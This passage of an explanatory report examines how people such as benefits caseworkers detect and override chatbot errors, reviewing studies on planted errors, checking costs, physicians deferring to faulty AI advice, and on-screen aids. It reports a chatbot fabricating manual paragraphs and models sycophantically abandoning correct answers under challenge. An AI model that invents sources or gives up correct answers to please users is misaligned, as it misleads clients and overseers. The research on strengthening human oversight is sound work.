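| Correct replies she flags | 5 | 245 |
| Share of her flags that are right | 75% | 6% |

In training, three out of four replies she flagged contained errors. At work, only about one in seventeen does, although she is just as good at the task. She is likely to conclude that she is too suspicious. If her criterion then rises from 0 to 1, she will flag only about 46 correct replies, but she will catch about 7 of the 20 errors instead of 15. Her practice score is therefore a poor guide to how many errors she will catch a few months later.

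Whether she should become less suspicious depends on what happens when she flags a reply. The rule for the best threshold, β*, implies that she should demand 49 times as much evidence when the error rate falls from one in two to one in fifty, if false alarms and missed errors remain as harmful as before. That is reasonable if flagging a reply means rejecting it, but a false alarm does little harm if she only has to look something up.

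At two minutes a check, the 245 false alarms would take about eight hours, and the 46 would take an hour and a half. The office would spend over six and a half extra hours to catch about eight more errors in every thousand replies. That may be worthwhile where a wrong answer could make a family lose its food benefits. After the check, it matters much less how rarely the chatbot invents things, because a manual that ends at paragraph 412.5 is strong evidence that the chatbot invented paragraph 412.7.

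The trainer can correct for a practice set in which half the replies are wrong in several ways. The trainer can tell trainees the real error rate and go through the table above with them, so that a run of false alarms doesn't surprise them. The trainer can also follow the 40 replies with a longer set at the real rate, such as 100 replies with two errors, and give the results at the end. Trainees would learn little about errors from the longer set, but they would experience checking twenty replies and finding nothing. No trial has tested either measure. Making errors less rare is a better-tested remedy.

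### Bursts of practice and planted errors

Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for the low-prevalence effect in 2007, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that helped people find more of the rare targets was interrupting the work with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, so part of the gain probably came from greater suspicion.

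Bursts of frequent targets also help professionals. In a later study by Wolfe and colleagues, airport security agents looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the agents did better in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

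Becker and colleagues tested whether the extra targets could be scattered through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback to 250 ordinary ones helped people find more of the ordinary targets, whether the additions came in one burst, with a T in half of them, or were scattered one at a time, with a T in every one. False alarms did not rise, but they were so rare in this easy task that we can't tell from this result whether planted targets improve sensitivity or only increase suspicion.

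The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When people searched for both Ts and Os and all the planted targets were one letter, they found more of that letter but no more of the other. In another experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets, and people's catch rate for it rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their catch rate for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been due to chance. Planted targets helped even without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common. Feedback did seem to help with the letter planted less often.

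This resembles the spacecraft result, in which experience with one kind of failure did not protect people against the other. If an office planted only invented paragraphs in its caseworkers' queues, the caseworkers might catch more invented paragraphs but no more wrong sums than before.

Airports already plant test cases on a large scale through threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns afterwards that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports, under European Union rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without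 it.

Planted errors have to look real, or people may learn to spot signs of planting. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from one airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons projected into bags. The office could avoid much of this problem by planting mistakes its chatbot has actually made.

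*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. But a second reader for every chatbot reply would double the work, while planting errors adds only a few replies. If two replies in a hundred are wrong, planting nine errors per hundred real replies would raise the share of wrong ones to about 10%. The software would have to withdraw each planted reply as soon as the caseworker had judged it, so that no client received a decision based on it.

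## From recognizing an error to overriding it

A caseworker who suspects an error in a chatbot's reply must decide how much time to spend checking it and, if the check confirms the error, what to put in its place. Knowing the kind of error can help with both decisions, although she can only guess at the kind before she checks.

### A response for each kind of error

| What the check confirmed | What to do about it | What to look at next |
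|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Remove the invented source and look for a real one that supports the claim | Whether the claim is true; if no source turns up, drop it |
| Outdated knowledge | Look up the fact for the date that matters and replace the old one | Every sum or conclusion that used the old figure |
| Misattribution | Find what the source says and correct the claim to match | Whether another source supports the original claim |
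| Reasoning slip | Redo the faulty step, or pass it to an expert | Every conclusion that rests on that step |

The wrong response can add a new error or leave the original one in place. If the caseworker deletes the true 20-hour rule because paragraph 412.7 doesn't exist, the student will seem to qualify. If she decides that the false claim about library wages only needs a better paragraph number, it stays in the reply.

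These pairings follow from the definitions. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who can name an error choose better responses to it.

### When a check is worth the time

Suppose that a wrong answer costs L minutes of work to put right later, and that p is the chance that a reply contains the error a check looks for. Accepting the reply unchecked then costs p × L minutes on average. A check takes c minutes and finds the error, if there is one, with probability s. With the check, the average cost is c + p × (1 − s) × L, because some errors still get through. The check saves more than it costs when

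p × s × L > c

The two cases below use invented figures. The reasoning check in them is long, such as working out whether an exemption applies to this student. A short check, such as adding 12 and 7, takes seconds and would pass easily.

| | Citation check | Reasoning check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the check finds it (s) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Loss avoided (L) | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
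| Average saving (p × s × L) | 2.7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Cost of the check (c) | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Worth doing? | Yes | No |
| Chance of error needed to break even | 1.9% | 50% |

The reasoning check would be worth doing if the chance of error were above 50%, or if a mistake did more harm than ten hours of lost work. The imaginary chatbot was wrong on half of its answers about students with two jobs, so checking those answers would exactly break even. A wrong refusal that leaves a family without food benefits for a month may well be worse than losing ten hours of work, although that harm is hard to measure in minutes.

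The rule also shows when it helps to guess the kind of error in advance. Suppose a caseworker thinks a reply that looks wrong has a 60% chance of containing an error. If she has no idea which of the four kinds it is, each has a 15% chance, and the long reasoning check saves only 4.5 minutes on average. If she has good reason to suspect a reasoning slip, she can assign the whole 60% to that kind. The check then saves 18 minutes on average, so she should do it. The guess hardly matters for a citation check, which is worth a minute even on a reply that looks fine. Training in the kinds of error should therefore help most where checks take a long time.

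False alarms make checking less worthwhile. If the citation check wrongly rejected one real source in twenty, and each wrong rejection also wasted an hour, false alarms would add an average of 2.85 minutes per reply, more than the 2.7 minutes the check saves. A caseworker who took every failed search as proof of fabrication might do no better.

The loss avoided also depends on what the overseer can do once she has found the error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) mathematically models a worker who can do a task herself, accept an AI system's output, or check the output and redo the task if she finds a mistake. In this model, the loss avoided is L = r × V − w, where r is the chance that she redoes the task correctly, V is how much better a right result is than a wrong one, and w is the cost of redoing the task.

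For a non-expert, r may be small. If her only remedy is to redo the work herself, and V is 60 minutes, r is 0.3 and w is 20 minutes, then L is minus 2 and no check is worth any time. If she can instead hand the case to a supervisor who gets it right 95% of the time in the same 20 minutes, L rises to 37 and the citation check is worthwhile again. Whether a non-expert should check at all can therefore depend on whether she has access to someone who knows the answer.

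A worker may also count only the losses that fall on her. A wrong refusal mostly harms the client, but checking takes the caseworker's time and effort. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi prove that under their assumptions a perfectly rational worker can check too little for her employer's purposes, even without automation bias. In their model, a small difference in checking ability can also determine whether a worker checks outputs or accepts them all. People do seem to respond to both effort and potential harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with an AI system's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient.

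### Disagreeing with the AI and changing a rating

The rule assumes that overseers will act on the errors they find. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) separately measured whether raters noticed errors and whether they acted on them. In the study, 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored each video from 1 to 5 on their own. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had planted errors by moving some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and kept 26 of these errors after discarding the doubtful ones. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

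The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong, changing 21% of 312 ratings beside planted scores and 17% of 960 beside correct ones.

Dong and colleagues correctly conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without changing their ratings, but this is weaker evidence of a failure to override than it sounds. Each rater had already recorded her own score, so a rater who spotted a false AI score and kept her own had in effect rejected the AI's. The harmful response was to move towards the false score, and the researchers report that 17% of the revised ratings beside planted errors did so.

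The caseworker, by contrast, has no earlier answer on record, so if she notices something odd and does nothing, the chatbot's answer goes to the client. An office can't assume that people who object to errors in an exercise will also stop them at work, where objecting takes an extra step.

Raters could also confirm the planted errors from the video, because the researchers excluded any that required outside knowledge. Raters did much worse when they lacked the knowledge needed to spot an error. For example, one video put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI judge pointed out the error, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation when they watched alone, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge.

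### Physicians who gave up correct answers

A heart-sound experiment gives clearer evidence of people failing to override. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports on 48 physicians (counting 18 final-year medical students) who classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI system's advice. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had written its advice themselves. The advice was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the heartbeat from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign of a malfunction.

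Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. They resisted some of the bad advice, since always following it would have given them 0% in that block. But from the second block onwards, they did worse with the AI than people did without it.

Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks. Yet in the last block, this group's accuracy after seeing the advice was 52.1%, below its unaided score. The advice in that block was always wrong, so the drop means that some participants gave up a correct answer of their own, which non-experts usually lack, for an incorrect one.

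Few of them realized that the system was failing. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that its reliability had declined, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Their trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in their own first answers also fell, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that when the AI disagreed with participants, they doubted themselves instead of the AI, perhaps because of the 96% figure. The teaching-video raters, by contrast, had been told to verify and not copy, and they seldom changed their minds. The tasks differ too much for us to attribute this to the instruction, but an office introducing a chatbot might reconsider opening with its accuracy rate.

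Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. A person and an AI system together should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants failed the first standard when the system was good and the second when it was bad. In the study, the decline was unusually fast and always came in the same order, and participants saw neither a patient nor other test results. Harmful advice also gets past people in real clinics. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation.

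### Screeners who overrode wrong risk scores

Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide whether a call about possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. From August 2016, a statistical tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros, so some of the scores the workers saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what each score should have been and compared both the displayed and the corrected scores with the workers' decisions.

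Workers' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigators who visited the families largely agreed with them, opening cases for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the others.

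Workers were less consistent when the tool had overestimated the risk. Among calls with the highest scores, they were clearly less likely to investigate if the true score was lower, but this pattern was not clear at other scores. Overriding the highest scores took more effort, because the tool marked the riskiest calls for mandatory investigation and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers investigated 66% of all marked calls and 57% of those marked by mistake, so they overrode the mark somewhat more often when it was wrong.

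The workers don't seem to have known about the fault, so they couldn't have named the error, and many may not have thought of the score as an error at all. But they had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and they could open the family's records, which still held the correct information. If these pointed to danger, a low score was one piece of evidence among several. This suggests that people can override well without classifying the mistake, provided they have evidence that doesn't come from the machine. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, had little to go on except the recording.

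*Better Together?* (2025), a later field experiment in child protection, offers similar evidence. Workers had a clear idea of what went into the tool's predictions, and they effectively combined those predictions with information of their own.

But both groups were experienced staff, and De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the hotline workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed. They ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well, but can't tell from their data. The food-assistance caseworker resembles these later hires. She has the manual and the student's payslips, which are independent of the chatbot, but little practice deciding a case from them. A course could have her decide some cases from the documents alone.

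### Telling the chatbot what is wrong

An overseer can ask the chatbot to correct a reply instead of correcting it herself. How well this works depends on how much she can tell it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had one model plant errors in good answers to hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. The errors swapped a cause with its effect, removed an essential detail, replaced one name with another, or reversed a condition. That model and a smaller one then tried to improve the answers, given different amounts of feedback.

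| What the model received | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A statement that something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A description of what was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| An explanation of how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each extra piece of information helped, and it helped the weaker model more. The third row comes closest to showing that identifying an error helps repair it more than objecting alone does. However, the advantage over a bare objection was only three points for the larger model and six for the smaller, and the feedback described the particular mistake instead of just naming its kind. The feedback also came from a model with full knowledge of the error, whereas a caseworker's description would often be vaguer and sometimes wrong.

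The content of the feedback mattered far more in the clinical audit by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, where the AI systems made the errors themselves. The systems worked through hospital cases in stages, receiving new test results at each one. The researchers found the first serious mistake in each of 150 runs and restarted the system from that point with different feedback. An instruction only to reconsider a rejected decision resolved 24.8% of the mistakes. A correction that gave the problem, the right action and the reason for it resolved 73.6%, and the same content in ordinary prose did about equally well. An overseer therefore needs to know the right action, but can explain it without a special format.

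Even after a good correction, later decisions still needed checking. Systems made a new, unrelated unsafe decision within the next two stages after 30.2% of detailed corrections and 19.7% of bare rejections. Few of the corrections were faulty. The researchers suspect that systems kept applying corrections that new test results had made out of date. A caseworker's single reply has no such later stages, but if the student brings a new payslip and she continues the same conversation, the chatbot may keep using the figure from her earlier correction.

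The caseworker may be able to tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested ways to correct such errors in small open models answering short factual questions. Of 81 wrong answers that one model had repeated when asked again, further repetition fixed two and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. A sentence retrieved from a document fixed 67% to 76% of such errors when it contained the answer, and at most 12% when it didn't. So the caseworker can paste in the current table of income limits and let the chatbot find the figure, even if she doesn't know it beforehand. She should then confirm the figure against the table.

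An unfounded objection can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Tran found that models changed many correct answers to wrong ones when the user suggested a plausible wrong answer, and that a bare "I think that's wrong" also unsettled correct answers. Stronger models vary in how they respond to a challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged eleven commercial models and found that on arithmetic problems one redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. If the caseworker already has the right limit, typing it into the reply is quicker than asking the model for a new reply, and it leaves the correct sentences unchanged.

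### When the overseer has no better answer

Overriding an answer is hardest for someone who rightly distrusts it but can't supply another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on the human effort that AI-assisted work still requires, points out that a person can learn that an output is wrong without learning what should replace it. For example, most of the Estonian pupils who rejected a wrong solution to a puzzle chose another wrong answer.

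Replacing an answer with a guess only makes sense if the guess is more likely to be right. Suppose the caseworker thinks the chatbot's answer about an exemption has a 40% chance of being right, and her own guess has a 30% chance. If those are her only choices, she should approve the chatbot's answer, even though she believes it is probably wrong.

She needs other choices, and an office can offer three. She can defer the decision until she has a missing fact, such as a letter from the student's employer. She can escalate it to a supervisor if she doesn't know the rules well enough. She can also abstain, for example by telling the student that she can't confirm the answer, or by deleting a doubtful sentence that the decision doesn't depend on. All three have drawbacks. Waiting may leave someone without food benefits, and a deleted sentence may have been true.

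The same arithmetic applies to escalation. If a supervisor takes 20 minutes and always finds the right answer, and a mistake wastes 60 minutes, escalating saves time on average once the chance of error exceeds one in three. The caseworker's own long reasoning check finds a mistake only half the time, so it saves time only when the chance of error is above 50%. For a hard question about the rules, she should therefore ask for help at a lower chance of error than would justify working it out alone. At a 5% chance of error she should do neither, because escalating would take 20 minutes and save three on average.

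Clear triggers make the choice easier than a general invitation to ask for help. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, an analysis of European rules for medical software, gives an example from prostate scans. If the image is poor or the AI's output seems inconsistent with it, the user should send the case to a radiologist and record why. For food assistance, the trigger might be any reply whose source the caseworker has found but can't interpret. Her note could then say "the 20-hour rule is in paragraph 408.2, but I can't tell whether unpaid training counts towards it". Saying what kind of problem remains is useful here even though she can't solve it, because the supervisor doesn't have to repeat the search.

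People may not use these options even when they are available. In the film-question experiments, participants could always decline to answer, and those with AI advice almost never did. When Marcoccia and colleagues mentioned the penalty for wrong answers once, at the start, it hardly changed how often people with AI declined (2%, against 1% without a penalty). In the next experiment, they showed the penalty beside every question, and the rate rose from 2% to 8%. They also stopped asking people how confident they were, so the reminders may not explain the whole increase.

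## Screen and workflow aids compared with training

The office could change what the caseworker sees on the screen, or the order in which she works, instead of training her. It could put a link beside each claim, flag doubtful sentences, or make her record her own answer before she reads the chatbot's. These aids work from her first day and don't depend on her remembering a lesson. But each can expose only some kinds of error, and some have made people better at judging their own performance without improving it.

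### Links, explanations and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. The participants looked for sources to confirm details and took contradictions as a sign that an answer was unreliable. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from a made-up model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included clickable sources.

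Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong, so both catches and false alarms fell, as happens when people become less suspicious. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, which suggests a higher d′, or a better ability to tell the two apart.

A link could help the caseworker find a fabrication or a misattribution, or an outdated figure if the linked page has a date. But she has to open it, and Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rarely did. Sources also made participants more confident and less likely to ask follow-up questions, so a link she never opens may only reassure her.

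Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. Contradictions could help overseers notice some reasoning errors, such as a reply that lists 12 hours and 7 hours and then says the student works at least 20. But the contradictions arose naturally in the models' responses, so the answers containing them may have differed from the others in other ways too. The researchers suggest highlighting contradictions on the screen, but did not test this in their experiment.

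*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from showing sources. People who work with data judged ten statements, and citations or program code made accurate statements seem more accurate to them, which should mean fewer false alarms. Citations may also have made errors more noticeable, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Another option is to show the model's confidence. UC Irvine (2025) describes research in which people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording reflected the model's confidence. Longer explanations only made people more confident. However, a confidence display doesn't identify the kind of error. It may also miss outdated knowledge, because a model can assign high confidence to a limit that was correct when it was trained but has since changed.

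People can also misread the display. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), one participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. The same work, with 5,151 participants, found that confidence and source indicators changed people's first impressions of an answer, but the effects vanished once people knew whether the answer was correct.

### Reliability cards and contrasting replies

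*Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"* (Welsch, 2026) compared four aids with an ordinary chatbot. The 917 participants solved 12 planning and organizing problems. A different group used each aid: a card about the chatbot's reliability on each task, contrasting replies, required pauses at set points, and reflection after each problem.

The cards and the contrasting replies made people less overconfident and more accurate about how well they had done. Across all the problems, their confidence also better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the experiment did not establish that their answers improved, or that on average they got better at telling right from wrong answers to the same problem. For the cards, one likely reason is that they show which problems the chatbot often gets wrong, but not whether its answer to the current problem is wrong.

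A card in the food-assistance office might show that the chatbot is right about students with two jobs only half the time. Like a failure pattern, the card would not identify which of the four kinds of error the chatbot had made. Contrasting replies could expose a fabrication or a reasoning slip if the second reply cites a different paragraph or reaches a different conclusion. They are less likely to expose an outdated limit, since both replies may repeat it.

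Better self-assessment could still help a caseworker. If she knows her answer is probably wrong, she can refer the case to a supervisor, whereas someone solving a puzzle alone can't do much with that knowledge.

Questions may help people judge an AI's advice better than statistics do. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI adviser. When the AI asked people reflective questions, they became more likely to follow its advice when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. People who saw a picture of the AI's past performance still tended to follow wrong advice. In the food-assistance office, such a question might be "How many hours does he work in total?", which would expose the reasoning slip. A question about the date of the income table would expose the old limit. But someone has to choose the questions, and the chatbot that made the error may not ask the right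 one.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

"Cognitive forcing" interrupts people's automatic acceptance of an AI's answer, for example by asking them to commit to their own answer before they see it. A 2026 trial tested this approach with 240 student teachers at a Chinese university, 218 of whom were included in the main analysis. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded its own choice before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading.

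When the recommendation was misleading, the group that judged first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6) and was much less likely to copy the recommendation completely. When the recommendation was good, that group's odds of being right were 18% lower, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

This possible loss of accuracy on good recommendations matters because most real advice is good. Suppose that people who see the recommendation first are right 50% of the time when it is misleading and 80% of the time when it is good. The trial's odds ratios would then imply that judging first raises accuracy by about 16 percentage points on misleading recommendations and lowers it by about 3 on good ones. If the loss is real, judging first would lower overall accuracy wherever fewer than about one recommendation in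 six was misleading. It would also take extra time on every case.

Other results are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which presents a tool against manipulative chatbots, reviews this research and describes an experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on the 373 participants, particularly those who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the heart-sound study, some physicians who had answered first still switched from correct answers to the AI's wrong ones.

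The results may differ because a first answer protects people only if they have good grounds for it. The teaching scenarios contained classroom evidence that pointed to the right plan, and judging first made the students use that evidence before the AI could distract them. Predicting whether a patient will become violent is much less certain, so a person's first answer is easier to abandon. The physicians had heard the recording, but they had also been told that the system was 96% accurate. These explanations are guesses, because the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and how they slowed people down.

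The caseworker often couldn't give a well-grounded answer herself, so requiring her to answer first might produce little more than a guess. She could instead write down what she can establish from the student's documents, such as his total hours, his wages and the date of his claim. Having 19 hours on paper would help her notice the reasoning slip, but not that paragraph 412.7 doesn't exist.

### When help from a model reduces corrections

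Some aids use a model to help people judge a model's work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The items included factual questions, reasoning problems and plans that might be unsafe for an AI agent to carry out. The study treated three raters as a committee and took their most common answer as the committee's answer.

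The unaided committees were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so choosing the right answer whenever they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers tested two ways of helping the raters. In the first, Sonnet supplied three possible answers, in random order, with a short reason for each. In the second, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

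| Committee accuracy | Three possible answers (Sonnet) | Task divided into parts (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Items the model got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. With three possible answers, the committees' accuracy fell 16 points on the third of items that Sonnet got wrong and rose 7 points on the two thirds it got right. An office that looked only at overall accuracy would miss that its overseers were correcting far fewer of the model's errors. Committees also judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly without help, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help.

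Raters still tended to follow the model's first choice when offered alternatives, even though they couldn't see which answer it had ranked first. When that choice was wrong and another of the three was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on items about deception and 16% on items about values. In the second method, Gemini often left raters little to do. On questions about culture, it filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

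Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational and do not claim that the help caused the changes. They also paired each method with a different model, so any difference between the methods could be due to the models. They judged whether the model got an item wrong by an answer it had given separately, not by the advice raters saw. On two sets of items, the model could search the web for that separate answer but not when helping raters. Even so, the figures show that raters with help shared more of the model's mistakes.

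### Warnings labelled by type of problem

A warning that names the problem could be both a screen aid and a lesson in kinds of error. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension in which a second language model checks every chatbot reply. A small notice under the reply indicates whether the model detected a problem. Clicking the notice shows the type of problem and a short explanation, and the extension can highlight the words that triggered the warning.

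Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the extension for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the harms AI can do, but their behaviour did not necessarily change in a discernible way. They used the extension in their own conversations, where nobody had planted errors, so the study can't show whether they caught more errors or raised fewer false alarms.

People may not have known from the labels what to do. One of the 14 types, "potential hallucination", covers specific claims that may be invented, false or unsupported. A claim that cites an invented paragraph would therefore get the same label as one that cites a real paragraph that doesn't support it, though the two need different checks. No type is specific to outdated knowledge or reasoning slips. For the food-assistance office, a label that named the check, such as "see whether paragraph 305 says this", would probably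 be more useful.

The second model can also be wrong. Elangovan and colleagues use a model from a different company by default, but in Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's errors correlated more strongly with Gemini's (0.60) than people's errors did with models' (0.41). A reply with no warning might then reassure the caseworker when she should check it, as unmarked scans seem to have reassured some radiologists.

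Verification tools may also just make people more cautious. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when it was badly wrong. The researchers concluded that verification tools could help restore scepticism.

### Reasoning written for someone to check

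Many models can show the steps that led to an answer, but the steps are often long and hard to follow. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model write each step so that a person could check it separately. Each step includes its goal, the assumed facts and the result. The reader can click to see which earlier steps a given step depends on, or correct one step and have the model redo the rest.

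The steps for the student's hours might be "12 + 7 = 19", "the rule requires at least 20" and "so he meets the rule". The mistake is much easier to see there than in a paragraph. The layout would not expose an invented source or an outdated limit, because they would appear in the steps as facts.

People found Schröppel's format more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but this doesn't show that they caught more errors. *Explaining Too Much?* measured performance, with 559 people solving ten problems in the style of an American law-school entrance test. A summary of the model's reasoning raised trust but did not improve people's results. People who saw full reasoning from a wordier model did worse than those who saw only the answer, and they overestimated their performance the most.

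Whether such an aid helps may depend on how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* summarizes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's work took less effort than doing the task without it. Breaking the work into separate steps can make arithmetic easy to check, but it doesn't give overseers expertise they lack.

### Training and an aid together

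The ideal experiment would give some people training, some an aid, some both and some neither, then record catches and false alarms for each kind of error. No experiment seems to have done this for the four kinds. The closest are the 2023 experiments by Mozannar and colleagues, in which some people received both lessons and on-screen recommendations. After lessons, people scored higher on the blurred photographs only if they had no recommendations, but higher on the exam questions only if they had recommendations. An office therefore can't assume that the benefits of training and an aid add together.

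By contrast, Lai and colleagues' tutorial on fake hotel reviews provided some benefit beyond that of on-screen highlights, perhaps because it taught the task itself.

*Knowing About Knowing* tested both a tutorial that revealed the AI's mistakes and explanations divided into logical units, with 249 participants. After the tutorial, people who had initially underestimated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) analysed a logical-reasoning experiment with a similar tutorial, possibly from the same data. The tutorial made people better at assessing their own performance, but their accuracy with misleading AI advice changed by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0). So a tutorial, like a reliability card, can improve people's self-assessment without much changing their decisions.

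Using an aid can also train people's own judgment. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people estimated probabilities for a series of images, first with feedback, then with an AI's predictions and finally alone. Their own estimates became better calibrated only if the AI's probabilities had been too cautious, not if they had been well calibrated. The aid that helps most with a current decision may therefore not be the one that people learn the most from.

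Sometimes an aid's only lasting effect is greater caution. Liu, Wei and colleagues had 31 people judge the credibility of social media posts about climate, first with a language model's help and then without it. The participants stayed more sceptical after the help ended, but they were judging posts rather than a model's output.

### Who should make oversight work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users. Companies and regulators tell people to double-check AI output but rarely give them the means to do it. Long use of AI can also weaken the skills that checking requires, and people who must approve one request after another stop reading them. A training course can't fix these problems, because using the tool wears down what the course taught.

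Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important points and screens that help people keep track of what the system is doing. They ask organizations that use AI to rotate staff, preserve their subject knowledge and teach them to recognize fatigue. They write about agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and base these recommendations on existing research without testing them. Their argument about giving overseers the means to do the job applies equally to an office that tells its caseworkers to check paragraphs but gives them no quick way to open the manual.

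There is also a good case for education. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people who oversee AI in military decisions need subject knowledge, training and support, because oversight fails when they treat the AI's suggestion as final. Some aids depend on such knowledge. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, warnings clearly helped only with woodpeckers, which people could already tell apart. The caseworker also keeps what she has learned when the office changes its software.

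General courses on AI may not provide that knowledge. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, Welsch suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. His colleague Daniela da Silva Fernandes calls for platforms that encourage reflection.

The two positions are compatible, since Mitchell and colleagues also ask for training. An office with a limited budget could sensibly leave finding and displaying the evidence to software and train people to interpret it.

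| Kind of error | What to build into the tool | What to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Look up every cited paragraph in the manual and flag those that are missing | What to do with a claim whose source is missing |
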